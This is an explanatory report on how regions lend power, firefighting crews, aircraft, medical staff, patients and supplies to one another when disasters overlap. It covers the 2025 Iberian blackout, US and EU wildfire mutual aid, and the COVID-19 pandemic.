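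Some homes can remain without power after transmission lines come back. At about 23:00, 70% of Spain's transmission substations were live, but supply covered only half of demand. Operators had to wait for enough generation before reconnecting each block of customers, and there were also problems in local networks.

### What the neighbours supplied

France sent 700 megawatts (MW) within minutes and later as much as 2,000 MW, while Morocco supplied 900 MW, according to Linnert and colleagues. Together they supplied at most about 2.9 gigawatts (GW), or 11% of the demand Spain had lost. Most of the power came from Spain's own plants. Output from its gas-fired stations rose from about 5 GW before the blackout to about 12 GW, and reservoirs and pumped-storage plants added more.

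France and Morocco had to make up more power than they sent to Spain, because they also lost the power they were due to receive from it. Just before the blackout, Spain was scheduled to export 1,000 MW to France and 800 MW to Morocco. Morocco therefore had to replace that 800 MW and find another 900 MW to send, a swing of 1.7 GW. France's swing peaked at about 3 GW. Many regions normally depend on a neighbour they may later have to help, and that neighbour's failure reduces their surplus just when it needs that surplus.

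Spain's four working nuclear reactors drew power from the grid during the restoration but supplied none. They had shut down safely, and emergency generators powered their cooling. Unlike the generators at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, these were not flooded, and outside power returned within hours.

The break-even share is a poor guide to this kind of aid because the borrowed power was such a small share of the total. A region needs line crews in proportion to its damage, but a blacked-out grid may need only a few hundred megawatts from outside to start plants that then supply the rest. One neighbour that still has power can therefore help a much larger system, but this aid is unavailable when every neighbour has also lost power.

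### Portugal's six hours alone

Portugal was in that position for the first part of the afternoon, because its only land neighbour, Spain, had no power to send. According to Gouverneur's slides, Spain began its restart with power from its neighbours and then added black starts, while Portugal began with two black starts and added power from Spain when it became available.

To restart the grid, the Portuguese operator, REN, used a 990 MW gas-fired plant in the north, Tapada do Outeiro, and a 159 MW hydroelectric plant farther south, Castelo de Bode. Tapada do Outeiro is kept only as a reserve and sells no power on the market. Both plants failed on their first attempts. Spain had a live substation eleven minutes after the collapse, but Portugal's first successful start took three hours and 38 minutes, and its second took nearly five hours.

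Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid about three and a half hours before Spain, despite Spain's head start. It had less than a quarter as much demand to restore, and from 18:36 it received power from Spain, which ENTSO-E says sped up the work. Portugal's recovery therefore shows how a modern grid restarts without a live neighbour, but only for the first six hours.

### How much slower without live neighbours

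None of the published investigations estimates how long Spain would have taken to restore power if France and Morocco had also lost it. The closest evidence is in La Moncloa's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, where the Spanish government's committee of inquiry found that several plants required to start without outside power could not do so stably. They joined the system only after voltage reached them from another island (a separately powered section of the grid), usually one supported by an international line.

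The committee concluded that these failures slowed the building of the "skeleton" of live lines from which operators restore customers. The failures would have done more harm if neighbouring grids had also been down, because the plants that failed would have had to wait for power from those that succeeded, and the successful islands would have been smaller and easier to knock out. Even with help from abroad, some islands collapsed and operators had to rebuild them.

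Spain would probably still have restarted without outside help. Its hydroelectric plants began black starts within the first hour, and at least some of them worked. Portugal managed two black starts with fewer plants to choose from. If Spain had taken as long as Portugal to get its first stable island, it would have started about three and a half hours later. Adding that delay to the actual finishing time gives only a rough estimate. Smaller islands can only be connected to smaller blocks of customers, which would have slowed every later step, but Spain's larger number of hydroelectric plants might have let it start faster than Portugal.

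Delay also makes later steps harder, because batteries and diesel generators keep telephone exchanges and substation controls working only for a limited time. In Spain, some distribution companies could not operate substations remotely even after voltage returned, so they had to send staff to do it by hand. La Moncloa also records poor communications between control centres and those crews, and in some cases between the national control centre and the distributors. The blackout was over within a day. If it had lasted two or three days, more of the backup power would have run out, and crews would have had less fuel to drive on.

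Conditions were otherwise favourable. The spring day was mild, no storm had brought down the lines, and the gas plants had fuel. The French grid was ready within minutes, and its operators had worked with their Spanish counterparts to damp swings in power and frequency in the half hour before the collapse. If the blackout had also covered France, Spanish operators would have had only Morocco to turn to, and its much smaller grid had itself been relying on Spanish power.

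ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) makes recommendations on restoration that cover plants' ability to start alone, testing, communications and the reconnection of customers. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the panel wants mandatory black-start tests every three years and after major changes to a plant's voltage controls or protection. Such tests should identify more of the plants that cannot start by themselves. Operators can't easily rehearse the rest of the restoration, because they would have to black out the whole country to run a full trial of joining electrical islands.

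## Wildfires: shared crews and aircraft when fire seasons overlap

Fire agencies usually lose outside aid gradually. Some regions have few fires even in a bad summer, so a commander who asks for ten crews may get six, or wait days for all ten. American agencies have tracked the strain on their crews since 1990, and their records show how aid declines as disasters begin to overlap.

### How fire agencies lend to one another

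American fire agencies divide the country into ten areas, each with its own coordination centre. When an area has no crew to spare, its centre passes the request to a national centre, which searches the other nine areas and then other countries.

Regions can lend each other crews and aircraft because they seldom burn at the same time. The National Interagency Coordination Center's *Wildland Fire Summary and Statistics Annual Report 2025* shows the main fire activity moving from Southern California in January to the southern Plains and Appalachians in March, the Midwest in May, Alaska in late June, the interior West in July and August, and Washington state in early September. One crew can work in several of these places in a year.

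Alaska's 2025 fires came at a time when other states could help. By 5 July they had pushed the state to the highest of five levels of strain, but the contiguous states were less busy, and more than 25 states sent help, according to the National Park Service's *Strong National Support for AK*. A week later, fires elsewhere raised the national level, but by then cooler, wetter weather was calming the fires in Alaska.

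Canada's provinces and territories share crews in the same way. In 2021, late-season rain in Yukon freed crews to go to British Columbia, according to the Canadian Interagency Forest Fire Centre's *Canada Report 2021* (2022). In 2025, the United States sent Canada 20 crews, 154 individual specialists and an airtanker, and three Canadian crews went to Southern California.

Fire seasons are furthest apart in countries in opposite hemispheres. Extreme fire weather seldom strikes the United States and Australia at the same time, even from August to October, when the northern season is ending and the southern one is starting, according to Yin, Abatzoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing synchronicity of global extreme fire weather*. The national centre needed little southern help in 2025. It lists one arrival from New Zealand, who joined its forecasting staff.

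### Preparedness levels

US coordinators rate the strain with a national preparedness level from 1 to 5, based on the weather, the state of the vegetation, fire activity, and how many crews and aircraft are still available (National Interagency Fire Center, *National Preparedness Levels*, 2020). At level 4, the busy areas draw heavily on the quiet ones. At level 5, all national crews and aircraft are committed, and even the quiet areas are approaching "drawdown", the minimum they keep for new fires of their own (National Park Service, *National Wildfire Preparedness Levels*).

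The yearly counts in the national centre's report add up as follows.

| Period | Years that reached level 5 | Days at level 5 | Average days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 3 of 10 | 74 | 7 |
| 2000–2009 | 7 of 10 | 277 | 28 |
| 2010–2019 | 4 of 10 | 104 | 10 |
| 2020–2025 | 3 of 6 | 172 | 29 |

The country spent a little under 5% of those 36 years at level 5. Nineteen of the years had no days at that level, and the other seventeen averaged 37 each. The yearly average has not risen steadily by decade, and was about as high in the 2000s as in the 2020s. Days at level 5 are also an imperfect measure of fire, because hiring more crews can lower the level and losing crews can raise it.

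A town can be in danger even when the national level is low. The level was only 2 when the Palisades and Eaton fires broke out in Southern California in January 2025, so most of the country's crews were free. Winds gusting to 100 mph drove the fires, which destroyed about 16,000 buildings and killed more than 30 people. The national centre activated military airtankers on 9 January, two days after the windstorm began. Distant aid often arrives after the first hours of a fire, though it can still help if the fire burns for weeks.

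### What changes at level 5

The country reached national preparedness level 5 on 18 July 2026. Since 2010, it had reached that level so early only in 2021 and 2024, according to NOTUS's *U.S. Firefighting Resources Are Already Maxed Out*. The same day, the National Multi-Agency Coordinating Group, which sets priorities among fires, issued new rules in *Management of Suppression Resources at National Preparedness Level 5* (2026).

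Under these rules, local units must consult a national coordinator before they assign any crew returning from its rest days, even to a new fire. The national group decides whether a crew may stay longer than planned, and it rarely agrees. It can tell areas to contribute to a national reserve, and it asks busy areas to form teams that move from fire to fire for short, critical jobs. It can also reassign the crews that an area has held back as its drawdown minimum, the number it keeps for its own fires.

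That last power differs sharply from EMAC's rules, under which a state may keep whatever it needs to protect itself. At level 5, a national body can take some of the crews an area would have kept and send them where it thinks they will do the most good. It still has to choose which fires will get fewer crews than they need, and an area that gives up its minimum is less able to stop a new fire while it is small.

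### How often requests go unfilled

The national centre marks a request "unable to fill" when it cannot find what an area has asked for. Its figures exclude orders that areas filled themselves, so they are a fairly direct measure of outside aid. The table shows the 2025 results, excluding requests that areas cancelled.

| Type of request | Requests | Unfilled | Share unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopters | 716 | 206 | 29% |
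| Fire engines | 2,375 | 496 | 21% |
| Planes | 4,123 | 738 | 18% |
| Crews | 1,862 | 332 | 18% |
| Individual specialists | 21,376 | 3,779 | 18% |
| Mobile showers | 165 | 2 | 1% |
| Mobile kitchens | 98 | 1 | 1% |

About one in five requests for firefighters or their machines went unfilled, even though the year had no days at level 5 and over two million fewer acres burned than the ten-year average. Caterers and showers were almost always available. A commander whose request is refused may accept a substitute or order again, so some of these refusals may have done little harm and others may count the same need twice.

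The shortage was much worse in August 2026. Over 72 hours, more than 600 requests for people, aircraft and equipment went unfilled, according to National Forest Advocates (2026), which cites an internal dataset that the Guardian reviewed. That is about 200 a day, compared with an average of 15 a day in 2025. The comparison exaggerates the change because the 2025 average includes the winter, and the two datasets may also count requests differently.

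The scarcest help was the incident management team, a group of at least 24 experienced people who run the response to a large fire. Rahim (2026), in *Firefighting resources are 'critically low' in record fire year*, reported from federal memos that the country had 38 teams for the most complex fires and that at times all of them were in use. Difficult fires also kept teams longer than planned, which delayed their move to the next fire. In the crew-time formula, these longer stays are equivalent to a rise in W, the work each stricken region needs.

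Overlapping fires were only part of the reason. By 18 August, fires had burned 7.3 million acres, the most by that date in daily records since 1994. But the number of such teams had also fallen by 17% from 46 in 2023, and the Trump administration had dismissed 3,400 Forest Service employees in 2025. Officials told Rahim that they had spared frontline firefighters, but several fire experts said the cuts had removed the experienced managers that large fires need. Canon (2026) also found leadership posts going unfilled in *Firefighters sound alarm as US faces critical staffing shortage*. The 2026 figures do not show how much of the problem was due to more fire and how much to fewer people.

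### Europe's shortfall in 2017

European countries share crews and aircraft through the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, which dates from 2001. An overwhelmed country sends a request to a coordination centre in Brussels, the centre circulates it, and other governments decide what to offer. By 2017 governments had also registered some crews and equipment in a voluntary pool, but they could still decline to send them.

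In 2017 the mechanism delivered assistance for only 10 of the 17 requests countries made for help with forest fires, according to the European Parliament's summary of the reform proposals that followed. The unmet share, 41%, is not comparable with the American rates, because each European request was a whole country's appeal, while an American one may be for a single engine.

According to the summary, the mechanism had poor results because governments had often reached the limits of their own capacity, and because they had little incentive to lend when the EU paid only part of the transport costs. Operating aircraft and crews usually costs much more than transporting them. The summary doesn't state how many of the seven failures each reason explains, so they can't all be counted as evidence of overlapping fires.

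### rescEU

The EU responded in March 2019 by creating rescEU, a jointly funded reserve that began with firefighting planes and helicopters. Instead of waiting to buy a fleet, the EU offered governments money during a transition phase to make their own aircraft available (EU Reporter, 2019). A request for help first goes to all 37 countries in the mechanism, which can make offers, and the EU draws on rescEU if those offers are not enough, according to *The EU sends planes and firefighters as wildfires ravage France and Spain*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

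This arrangement gave countries more reason to lend their aircraft, but they might still need those aircraft themselves. In 2022, after 11 requests for help since June, the EU's crisis commissioner, Janez Lenarčič, told governments that European capacity had "reached its limit" (The Brussels Times, *Capacity to fight forest fires has 'reached its limit,' says EU Commission*).

For 2025 the reserve had 22 planes and four helicopters, and almost 650 firefighters were stationed in high-risk areas of southern Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *EU organises more firefighters to fight wildfires this summer, aircraft still insufficient*. In a single week that August, Greece, Spain, Bulgaria, Montenegro and Albania all asked the EU for help. Spain had never done so for forest fires before, and two rescEU planes based in France were due there the next day, according to the European Commission's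 *EU Civil Protection Mechanism responds to multiple wildfires across the continent* (2025). To help Greece, the Commission turned to two Swedish planes that were then in Bulgaria, which had also asked for help. The reserve could respond quickly, but it was already moving the same few aircraft between countries that needed them. Fires burned more than a million hectares in the EU that year.

The 2026 season was a harder test because large countries had wildfires at the same time. Portugal asked for help on 3 July, and 118 Spanish firefighters with 45 vehicles arrived within hours, along with three rescEU aircraft from Italy and Spain. Two days later France asked too, and the European Commission sent four planes from Sweden and Cyprus, according to its *EU deploys wildfire support* (2026). By the end of July, Spain needed help itself.

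By 27 July, France had received seven planes and four helicopters, and Spain had received six planes and three ground teams (Pacheco, 2026, *'Out of capacity'*). At least nine of the reserve's 22 planes had therefore gone to neither country. Officials told Pacheco that they could not send the whole fleet because member states own or operate the aircraft, and many of those states had severe fires at home. Some aircraft were also unsuitable for particular fires or terrain.

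Kiorri (2026) reported in *What tools does the EU have to fight wildfires?* that Greece, Italy and Portugal were among those helping Spain. Officials were warning at the time that the heatwave could spread large fires to the same three countries, according to Aktan (2026) in *EU coordinates wildfire aid for France and Spain*. If it had, Spain could have lost help from some of them while competing with them for aircraft.

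rescEU still did better than the voluntary pool had done in 2017, in that France, Spain and Portugal all received aircraft within days. How much of their need it met is less clear. More planes might not have stopped the worst fires, either. In one Spanish fire the flames advanced at about six kilometres an hour, while ground crews could contain it at only about 300 metres an hour.

The EU is buying 12 planes and five helicopters of its own, which no government could keep back for fires at home. Deliveries will not finish until 2030. These aircraft will increase what Europe can send during an overlap, and so raise the break-even share, but 12 planes is one fewer than France and Spain received in July 2026. In October, after more than 686,000 hectares had burned that year, the Commission appointed an advisory group that will review rescEU and national capacities, among other things, according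 to The Brussels Times' *Wildfires force EU rethink on preparedness as firefighting fleet plan unveiled* (2026).

### Is dangerous fire weather coinciding more often?

Yin and colleagues tested this worldwide, using weather records from 1979 to 2024. They calculated the daily fire weather index, which combines temperature, humidity, wind and rain to measure how dry the vegetation is and how readily a fire would spread. They defined extreme fire weather as an index above its 90th percentile for 1991–2020. They then divided the world's land into 14 large regions. To measure overlap within a region, they counted the days when at least 30% of its burnable land had extreme fire weather. To measure overlap between regions, they counted the days when the average index was extreme in two or more of them.

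Overlap within regions increased significantly in 10 of the 14 regions, and overlap between regions increased significantly in 12. In several regions, including the contiguous United States, days of extreme weather shared with another region were three to seven times as common in 2001–2024 as in 1979–2000. Stricter definitions of extreme weather gave fewer days but the same pattern. Removing the modelled effect of human-caused climate change from the weather records eliminated more than half of the increase in most regions.

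Neighbouring countries often have extreme fire weather at the same time. Spain and Portugal have it on the same day about 19 days a year, and the number is growing by three days a decade. If each had such weather on a random 10% of days, they would coincide on fewer than four days a year. Most of the difference comes from their shared dry summer, but the overlap still makes the nearest helper unreliable. In 2021 a heat dome over western North America kept crews in both the United States and Canada heavily committed, which limited what either could lend. The United States spent 68 days at level 5 that year, the most in any year from 1990 to 2025.

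Extreme fire weather can coincide more often in two regions even if the correlation between them does not increase. Suppose two regions each have extreme fire weather on 10% of days, independently, so both have it on 1% of days. If warming doubles each region's share to 20% and they remain independent, both have it on 4% of days. Because the study uses a fixed threshold, its results include both this kind of increase and any increase in correlation. Both make it equally hard for dispatchers to find a free crew.

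### Why overlapping weather need not exhaust the crews

In Alaska and northern Canada, the area burned per day was 2.7 times as large on days of widespread extreme fire weather as in the five days before. But Yin and colleagues caution that widespread fire weather does not always bring widespread large fires, because fuel, ignition and firefighting also matter.

Fire weather can occur without many fires, as a windstorm in Colorado showed in December 2025. Gusts approached 100 mph and humidity fell below 20%, but utilities had shut off power lines that might have sparked fires, and only one significant fire started. Counts of fire weather therefore overstate how often crews will run short, though Yin and colleagues do not estimate by how much.

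Dispatchers can also use their existing crews more effectively. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (2026) combined a model of how fires spread with a method for assigning crews. Sharing crews across the American geographic areas saved 47,982 more acres than assigning them only within each area, an improvement of 15%. Such sharing is hard to carry out, according to the paper. The gain also depends on some areas needing their crews less than others, so it should shrink as more areas burn at once.

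Keeping fires small reduces the need for outside aid. Alexander Held, a forester at the European Forest Institute, told Kiorri that Portugal now spends half its fire budget on prevention and land management, and he would like other countries to do the same. Portugal still needed Spanish firefighters in early July 2026, but by the end of the month it was sending help to both Spain and France. One season is too little to show whether prevention or the weather allowed Portugal to send that help.

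## COVID-19: mutual aid and medical supplies when every region needed them

Some regions have crews to lend even in a bad fire season, but in March and April 2020 almost every region of the world was treating COVID-19 patients or expecting them within weeks, and all of them needed the same nurses, ventilators and masks. President Trump declared a nationwide emergency on 13 March. By 22 April he had approved major disaster declarations for all fifty states, the District of Columbia and five territories, according to *Stafford Act Declarations for COVID-19 FAQ* (Webster, Lee and Painter, 2020).

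By that measure, the disaster had reached every possible lender in the country. Some lending continued anyway, because patient numbers peaked at different times in different places.

### What American states lent each other

States routinely help each other in ordinary years. Between 2016 and 2019, more than half of the states asked for help through EMAC, all but one state sent it, and over 29,000 people deployed, according to CSG Midwest's *COVID-19 pandemic strained usual interstate resource sharing during emergencies* (2020).

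In the National Emergency Management Association's *California Shares Lifesaving Ventilators with Hard Hit States Through EMAC* (9 April 2020), Trina Sheets, who heads the association, explained why so little aid was moving through the compact it runs. States had been "understandably hesitant to share health and medical personnel, equipment, and supplies" because their own residents might need them immediately. California was an exception, lending about 500 ventilators to at least six states (New York, New Jersey, Illinois, Maryland, Delaware and Nevada) and Washington DC. Two other states had sent protective equipment and a team of public health managers.

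Forecasters expected California's peak in May, several weeks after New York's, so New York could use a ventilator first and return it before California needed it. Oregon lent New York 140 ventilators for similar reasons. Washington state, where the country's first known outbreak was easing, returned about 400 that it had received from the federal stockpile.

Uncertainty probably kept these loans smaller than they could have been. California's hospitals did not fill that spring, and its worst wave came the following winter, so the state could safely have lent more for a few weeks, but its officials could not have known that in April.

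Sheets hoped that states past their peaks would help those still approaching theirs. The timing of the waves allowed this for part of 2020, when COVID-19 crowded hospitals in the Northeast in April and in the South and West in July. That winter, most states had a surge at the same time. More than 130,000 people were in American hospitals with COVID-19 in early January 2021, over twice the peak of either earlier wave.

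Staff were harder to lend than machines. CSG Midwest reported that health workers who went to another state had to quarantine for 14 days on returning. A two-week deployment therefore kept the worker away from their employer for four weeks. Several governors partly got around this by issuing orders that let doctors licensed in other states treat patients by video. A specialist in a state with few cases could then advise a crowded hospital without travelling, but the hospital still needed nurses in person.

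### Travelling nurses and soldiers

Hospitals that could not borrow nurses tried to hire travelling nurses, who work for agencies on short contracts, often of about three months, and go where hospitals will pay for them. In spring 2020 many went to New York from places where hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and had few COVID-19 patients. There were fewer such places during later waves.

The American Hospital Association found that travelling nurses worked 3.9% of hospital nursing hours in January 2019 and 23.4% in January 2022. Their share of hospitals' spending on nurses rose from 4.7% to 38.6%. On those figures, hospitals paid about 1.2 times as much per hour for a travelling nurse as for a staff nurse in 2019, and about twice as much in 2022.

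Agency work grew more than the supply of nurses did. When a nurse resigns from a hospital in Ohio to take an agency contract in Michigan, Michigan gains a nurse and Ohio loses one. Higher pay can draw nurses out of retirement or persuade them to work longer hours, but training a new intensive care nurse takes more than a month.

The armed forces were another source of help. For *Civilian-Military Coordination During the U.S. National Response to COVID-19*, Nylen, Bashir and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on the response in the eastern United States. The National Guard set up field hospitals, helped with vaccinations and drove school buses. It was most useful for transport, building and organisation, which hospitals lacked. Providing medical staff was harder, because many of the Guard's doctors and nurses have civilian jobs in hospitals, and calling them up can leave those hospitals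 short of staff.

Hospitals also found extra staff within their own regions. Children's emergency departments had fewer patients than usual, so some of their doctors treated adults in the field hospitals, alongside retired staff and travelling nurses. Cancelling surgery freed more staff, although one person interviewed by Nylen and colleagues saw the consequences for other patients within a month. Another interviewee said the health system has just enough staff for normal times and may need to pay some people to be idle so that they are available in a crisis.

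### Italy's request and the transfer of French patients

European governments were just as reluctant at first. On 26 February 2020 Italy, which had Europe's first large outbreak, asked for masks through the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, the channel countries also use to request help with wildfires. No member state offered any. Two weeks later Italy's ambassador to the EU complained publicly that only China had responded.

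Most of the countries that received Italy's request had only a handful of known cases. They held back mainly because they expected to need the supplies themselves, so the mechanism failed before the disaster had disabled most of its members. Later, in March, France and Germany sent masks and the EU added a medical stockpile to rescEU. In April, doctors and nurses from Romania and Norway went to work in Lombardy.

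A region that cannot bring in staff and ventilators can send its patients to places that have them. France did this on a large scale. Its health ministry first opened more intensive care beds. Hospitals began transfers when they could not open any more beds and expected to run out within 48 to 72 hours, according to Sanchez, Vuagnat and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of ICU transfers on the mortality rate of patients with COVID-19*. Doctors travelled with the patients by ambulance, high-speed train, plane and helicopter. Many patients went from eastern France and the Paris area to the west, which the first wave had partly spared, according to *Inter-hospital transport of critically ill patients*.

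Between 1 March and 21 June 2020, French hospitals transferred 2,228 intensive care patients. Of these, 1,623 stayed within their region and 605 went to another region or another country. About 130 patients went from France to Germany, according to German government figures.

Four of mainland France's thirteen regions exceeded their normal intensive care capacity. Hospitals there admitted 11,975 intensive care patients and sent 559 of them, fewer than one in twenty, to other regions or abroad. But the transfers came when beds were scarcest. Nearly half of the patients who left their region had entered intensive care in the week of 23 to 29 March.

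About 14% of the patients transferred to another region or country died, compared with 27% of those who were not. This doesn't mean the journey improved anyone's chances, because doctors chose stable patients and, for flights, required a weight under 100 kilograms and modest oxygen needs. Sanchez and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but had no measure of how ill each patient was. Their results still suggest that doctors can move carefully chosen patients hundreds of kilometres without much harm. The main benefit probably went to the people who got the vacated beds, but the study did not measure it.

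Help across borders shrank as hospitals in more regions filled up. Dutch hospitals near the border sent patients to Germany in the first wave, but later the Dutch mostly moved patients within the Netherlands, according to *Impacts and Lessons Learned of the First Three COVID-19 Waves*. Belgium accepted no foreign COVID-19 patients during the first two waves. Transfers within countries continued for longer. A centre serving the west of the Netherlands arranged 1,720 of them by the end of 2021, and *Managing Hospital Capacity* reports that 733 patients left the region while 157 came in.

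### Load-balancing centres

American hospitals usually arrange patient transfers themselves, by phoning the larger hospitals they know. In 2020 those hospitals were often full, and a doctor in a small town could spend hours calling one after another. Several states set up load-balancing centres to do the searching. ASPR TRACIE, the US health department's information service for emergency planners, reviewed ten of them in *Medical Operations Coordination Centers (MOCC)/Patient Load-Balancing* (2022).

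A hospital that needs a bed calls a single number. In most centres, a doctor oversees the medical decisions, including whether the patient has to move or can stay with advice from a specialist by video. Coordinators then check a shared record of free beds, find a hospital that will accept the patient and arrange the ambulance. They can also move patients who don't need better care, to relieve a crowded hospital.

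The number of patients each centre placed ranged from fewer than ten to about 9,800. In eight of the ten states, hospitals could choose whether to take part, and many states had trouble persuading those with free beds to join. Small hospitals in one state feared that large ones would use the system to take their patients. Payment was also a problem, because a transfer to relieve crowding usually does not move the patient to a higher level of care. Some states solved this with a governor's order.

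The centres could find empty beds faster than doctors could by telephone, but they couldn't add beds. As beds ran short, they had to send patients farther away, which tied up ambulances for longer, especially in rural areas. Most of the centres have no continuing funding, although all ten states told ASPR TRACIE that they would use a centre again.

### Deaths in crowded hospitals

The case for moving patients rests largely on a study by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health, described in CIDRAP's *COVID-19 surges at US hospitals may have led to 6,000 deaths*. The study covered 144,116 adults admitted with COVID-19 to 558 hospitals between March and August 2020. The researchers calculated a surge index for each hospital, which compares its severity-weighted COVID-19 caseload with its number of beds. They then compared deaths, including discharges to hospice care, after adjusting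 for differences in patients' risks.

| Position on the surge index | Odds of death compared with hospitals in the lower half |
|---|---|
| 50th to 75th percentile | 1.11 |
| 75th to 90th percentile | 1.24 |
| 90th to 95th percentile | 1.42 |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 1.59 |
| Top 1% | 2.00 |

In all, 25,344 of the patients died. The researchers compared crowded hospitals with those that had no surge and estimated that crowding may have contributed to 5,868 of those deaths, or 23.2%. Officials often shorten this to nearly one in four COVID-19 deaths. The figure covers only patients in the hospitals studied, and many Americans with COVID-19 died elsewhere, including in nursing homes.

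Researchers could not assign patients to hospitals at random, so something other than crowding may explain part of the difference. For example, a full hospital may admit only the sickest people and send milder cases home, which would raise its death rate even if its care had not worsened. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the odds of death rose steadily with the surge index, and they rose for patients already on ventilators as well as for those on ordinary wards.

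The same group studied the Delta wave of June to December 2021 at 620 hospitals. Doctors had better treatments and more experience by then, but crowding still appeared to contribute to one in five COVID-19 deaths, according to CIDRAP's *Hospital caseload strain may have contributed to 1 in 5 COVID deaths*. This pattern held at both small hospitals and large, advanced ones.

Studies from other countries suggest a similar but narrower effect. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* found that COVID-19 patients in Ontario and Alberta were more likely to die when hospitals were crowded, but patients with five other conditions were not. *Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes* found that patients in Austrian intensive care units filled beyond capacity had an 18% higher risk of death in 2020–2022, but it found no significant link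 over the full decade it covered. Hospitals may handle ordinary busy periods well but struggle when hundreds of patients need the same scarce care.

Neither American study tested how many lives transfers would have saved. Patients could have been spread more evenly in 2020, because hospitals in the top tenth of the surge index treated 54% of them. The odds of death also climb most steeply near the top of the index, so moving a patient from an overwhelmed hospital to a quiet one should lower the odds at the first hospital more than it raises them at the second. This benefit shrinks as the quiet hospitals fill, and disappears once none are left.

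### Why masks, gowns and swabs ran short everywhere

Shortages of masks and gowns spread faster than the virus. Hospitals throw these items away after use, and before 2020 most kept only a few weeks' supply because they could easily buy more. COVID-19 made staff use far more of them. Factories, care homes and households began buying masks at the same time, including in places with no known cases.

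A few places made most of these goods. China produced about half of the world's masks, according to *At the Epicenter of COVID-19*, and Malaysia dominated the production of medical gloves. Two companies, one in northern Italy and the other in Maine, made most of the long nasal swabs used for testing. Masks also depended on melt-blown fabric, a hard-to-replace mat of very fine plastic fibres that traps particles. Few factories could make this fabric, though a clothing factory could learn to sew masks in days.

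China's production fell just as its need rose. The new year holiday and the lockdowns kept many factories closed in early February. By April China was making 200 million ordinary masks a day, which *Chinese whispers* reports was 34 times the February level. That implies a February output of about 6 million a day, compared with estimates of 10 to 20 million before the pandemic.

China also bought masks abroad and exported fewer, which left fewer for foreign buyers. *At the Epicenter of COVID-19* states that the government stopped all mask exports, while *Chinese whispers* describes a fall in net exports but does not establish whether there was a formal ban.

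In early March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) reported that, since the outbreak began, prices had risen sixfold for surgical masks, tripled for N95 respirators (tighter masks that filter the wearer's air) and doubled for gowns. The price of Chinese surgical masks rose by 182% between February and March, according to *The impact of COVID-19 on supply decision-makers*, a study of Spanish hospitals. These figures can't be combined because they use different starting points and markets.

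National stockpiles were far too small to fill the gap. American officials estimated in March 2020 that a severe pandemic would require about 3.5 billion N95 respirators in a year, and the federal stockpile held roughly 1% of that. The government had released tens of millions of respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. By early April 2020, it had distributed about 90% of the stockpile's protective equipment. France had about 750 million surgical masks in its state reserve at the end of 2017, but only about 100 million usable ones two years later, after tests found most of the old stock below standard.

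### Export restrictions

By 23 April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had responded to the pandemic by banning or restricting exports to keep supplies at home, according to the WTO's *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020). The restrictions most often covered masks and face shields, followed by protective clothing and disinfectant, and some governments also restricted food and toilet paper. A later count in *Deglobalization, reconfiguration, or business as usual?* included nearly 90 countries and more than 284 measures.

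World trade rules generally forbid export bans but allow temporary ones to relieve a critical shortage of essential goods. Like the similar exception in EMAC, this exception works well when only one member has a shortage. In 2020 dozens of countries could invoke it at once, and the WTO warned of a domino effect, in which each ban raises the world price and pushes the next exporter to impose its own.

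The restrictions affected even close partners. France and Germany banned exports of protective equipment to other EU countries until the European Commission replaced national bans with a common system of export permits, according to *Public Healthcare Procurement Strategies in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The US government asked 3M to stop sending American-made masks to Canada and Latin America, though its later export rules exempted Canada and Mexico. Governments that restricted exports often chose to keep supplying some countries. *Can COVID-Era Export Restrictions Be Deterred?* found that they applied their restrictions to an average of 34 trading partners.

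Buyers often could not tell which suppliers were still allowed to ship. By late April, only 39 of the 72 WTO members with export restrictions had formally reported them, counting EU countries separately. Goods that could legally be exported were also hard to ship by air, since much air cargo travels in the holds of passenger planes, and airlines had grounded most of them.

### Hoarding and physical shortage

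In 2020, hospitals ran out of masks both because the world had not made enough and because other people were storing them. Better sharing can solve the second problem, but the first requires more production. The two are hard to tell apart because hoarding looks like extra demand.

A hospital can hoard supplies without panic or greed. Suppose it uses 1,000 masks a day and keeps 15 days' supply. To build that up to 60 days' supply within a month, it orders 75,000 masks instead of the usual 30,000. Its orders are two and a half times as large, although it uses no more masks than before. If it places the same order with three suppliers in the hope that one will deliver, manufacturers see an even larger rise.

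At first, the shortage of ordinary medical masks may have been due to poor distribution. In early March the WHO estimated that the response to COVID-19 needed 89 million of them a month worldwide, less than China's normal output alone. But that estimate left out the masks that surgeons and factory workers use every day, and it quickly became too low as large outbreaks followed in New York, London and Madrid.

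Other goods were physically in short supply, so sharing could not have filled every order. Officials in Zimbabwe described a manufacturer of laboratory test cartridges that had more orders than it could fill and decided how many each country would get. Zimbabwe also ran short of HIV and malaria tests after factories switched their production lines to COVID-19 products, according to *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Medical Product Procurement*.

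Romanian hospitals lacked intravenous medicines in March 2020 because neighboring Serbia, where factories made them, had closed its borders and restricted exports, according to *The Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Trade*.

Joint buying can reduce bidding between neighbouring regions. In early May 2020 seven northeastern American states agreed to look for suppliers together and combine their orders. Shortages began to ease that month, before the states had set up a joint purchasing programme, and they turned to coordinating how to reopen businesses.

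### How quickly supplies recovered

One interpretation of these months is that cooperation collapsed. Italy's partners ignored its first request, EU members banned sales to each other, and most American states kept their staff and equipment. The physician Vineet Chopra described the prevailing approach as "every hospital for itself" in an editorial on the study of crowded hospitals.

The opposing interpretation is that trade and new production ended most shortages within months. China made 200 million masks a day by the spring, at least ten times its normal output, and was gradually resuming exports by June. Europe's mask imports from January to July 2020 were nearly sixteen times those of a year earlier. Even if that figure measures spending and prices were almost triple throughout the period, Europe would have received more than five times as many masks. Worldwide imports of protective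 equipment almost quadrupled in 2020, according to *EU27 regional trade networks for medical products in fight against Covid-19 pandemic*.

The time needed to expand production varied by product. Existing mask factories could add shifts in days and new sewing machines in weeks, but a new line for melt-blown fabric took about half a year to build. The swab maker in Maine received federal money in late April and had a second factory running by the summer. Meanwhile, hospitals and universities 3D-printed plastic swabs to cover part of the shortage.

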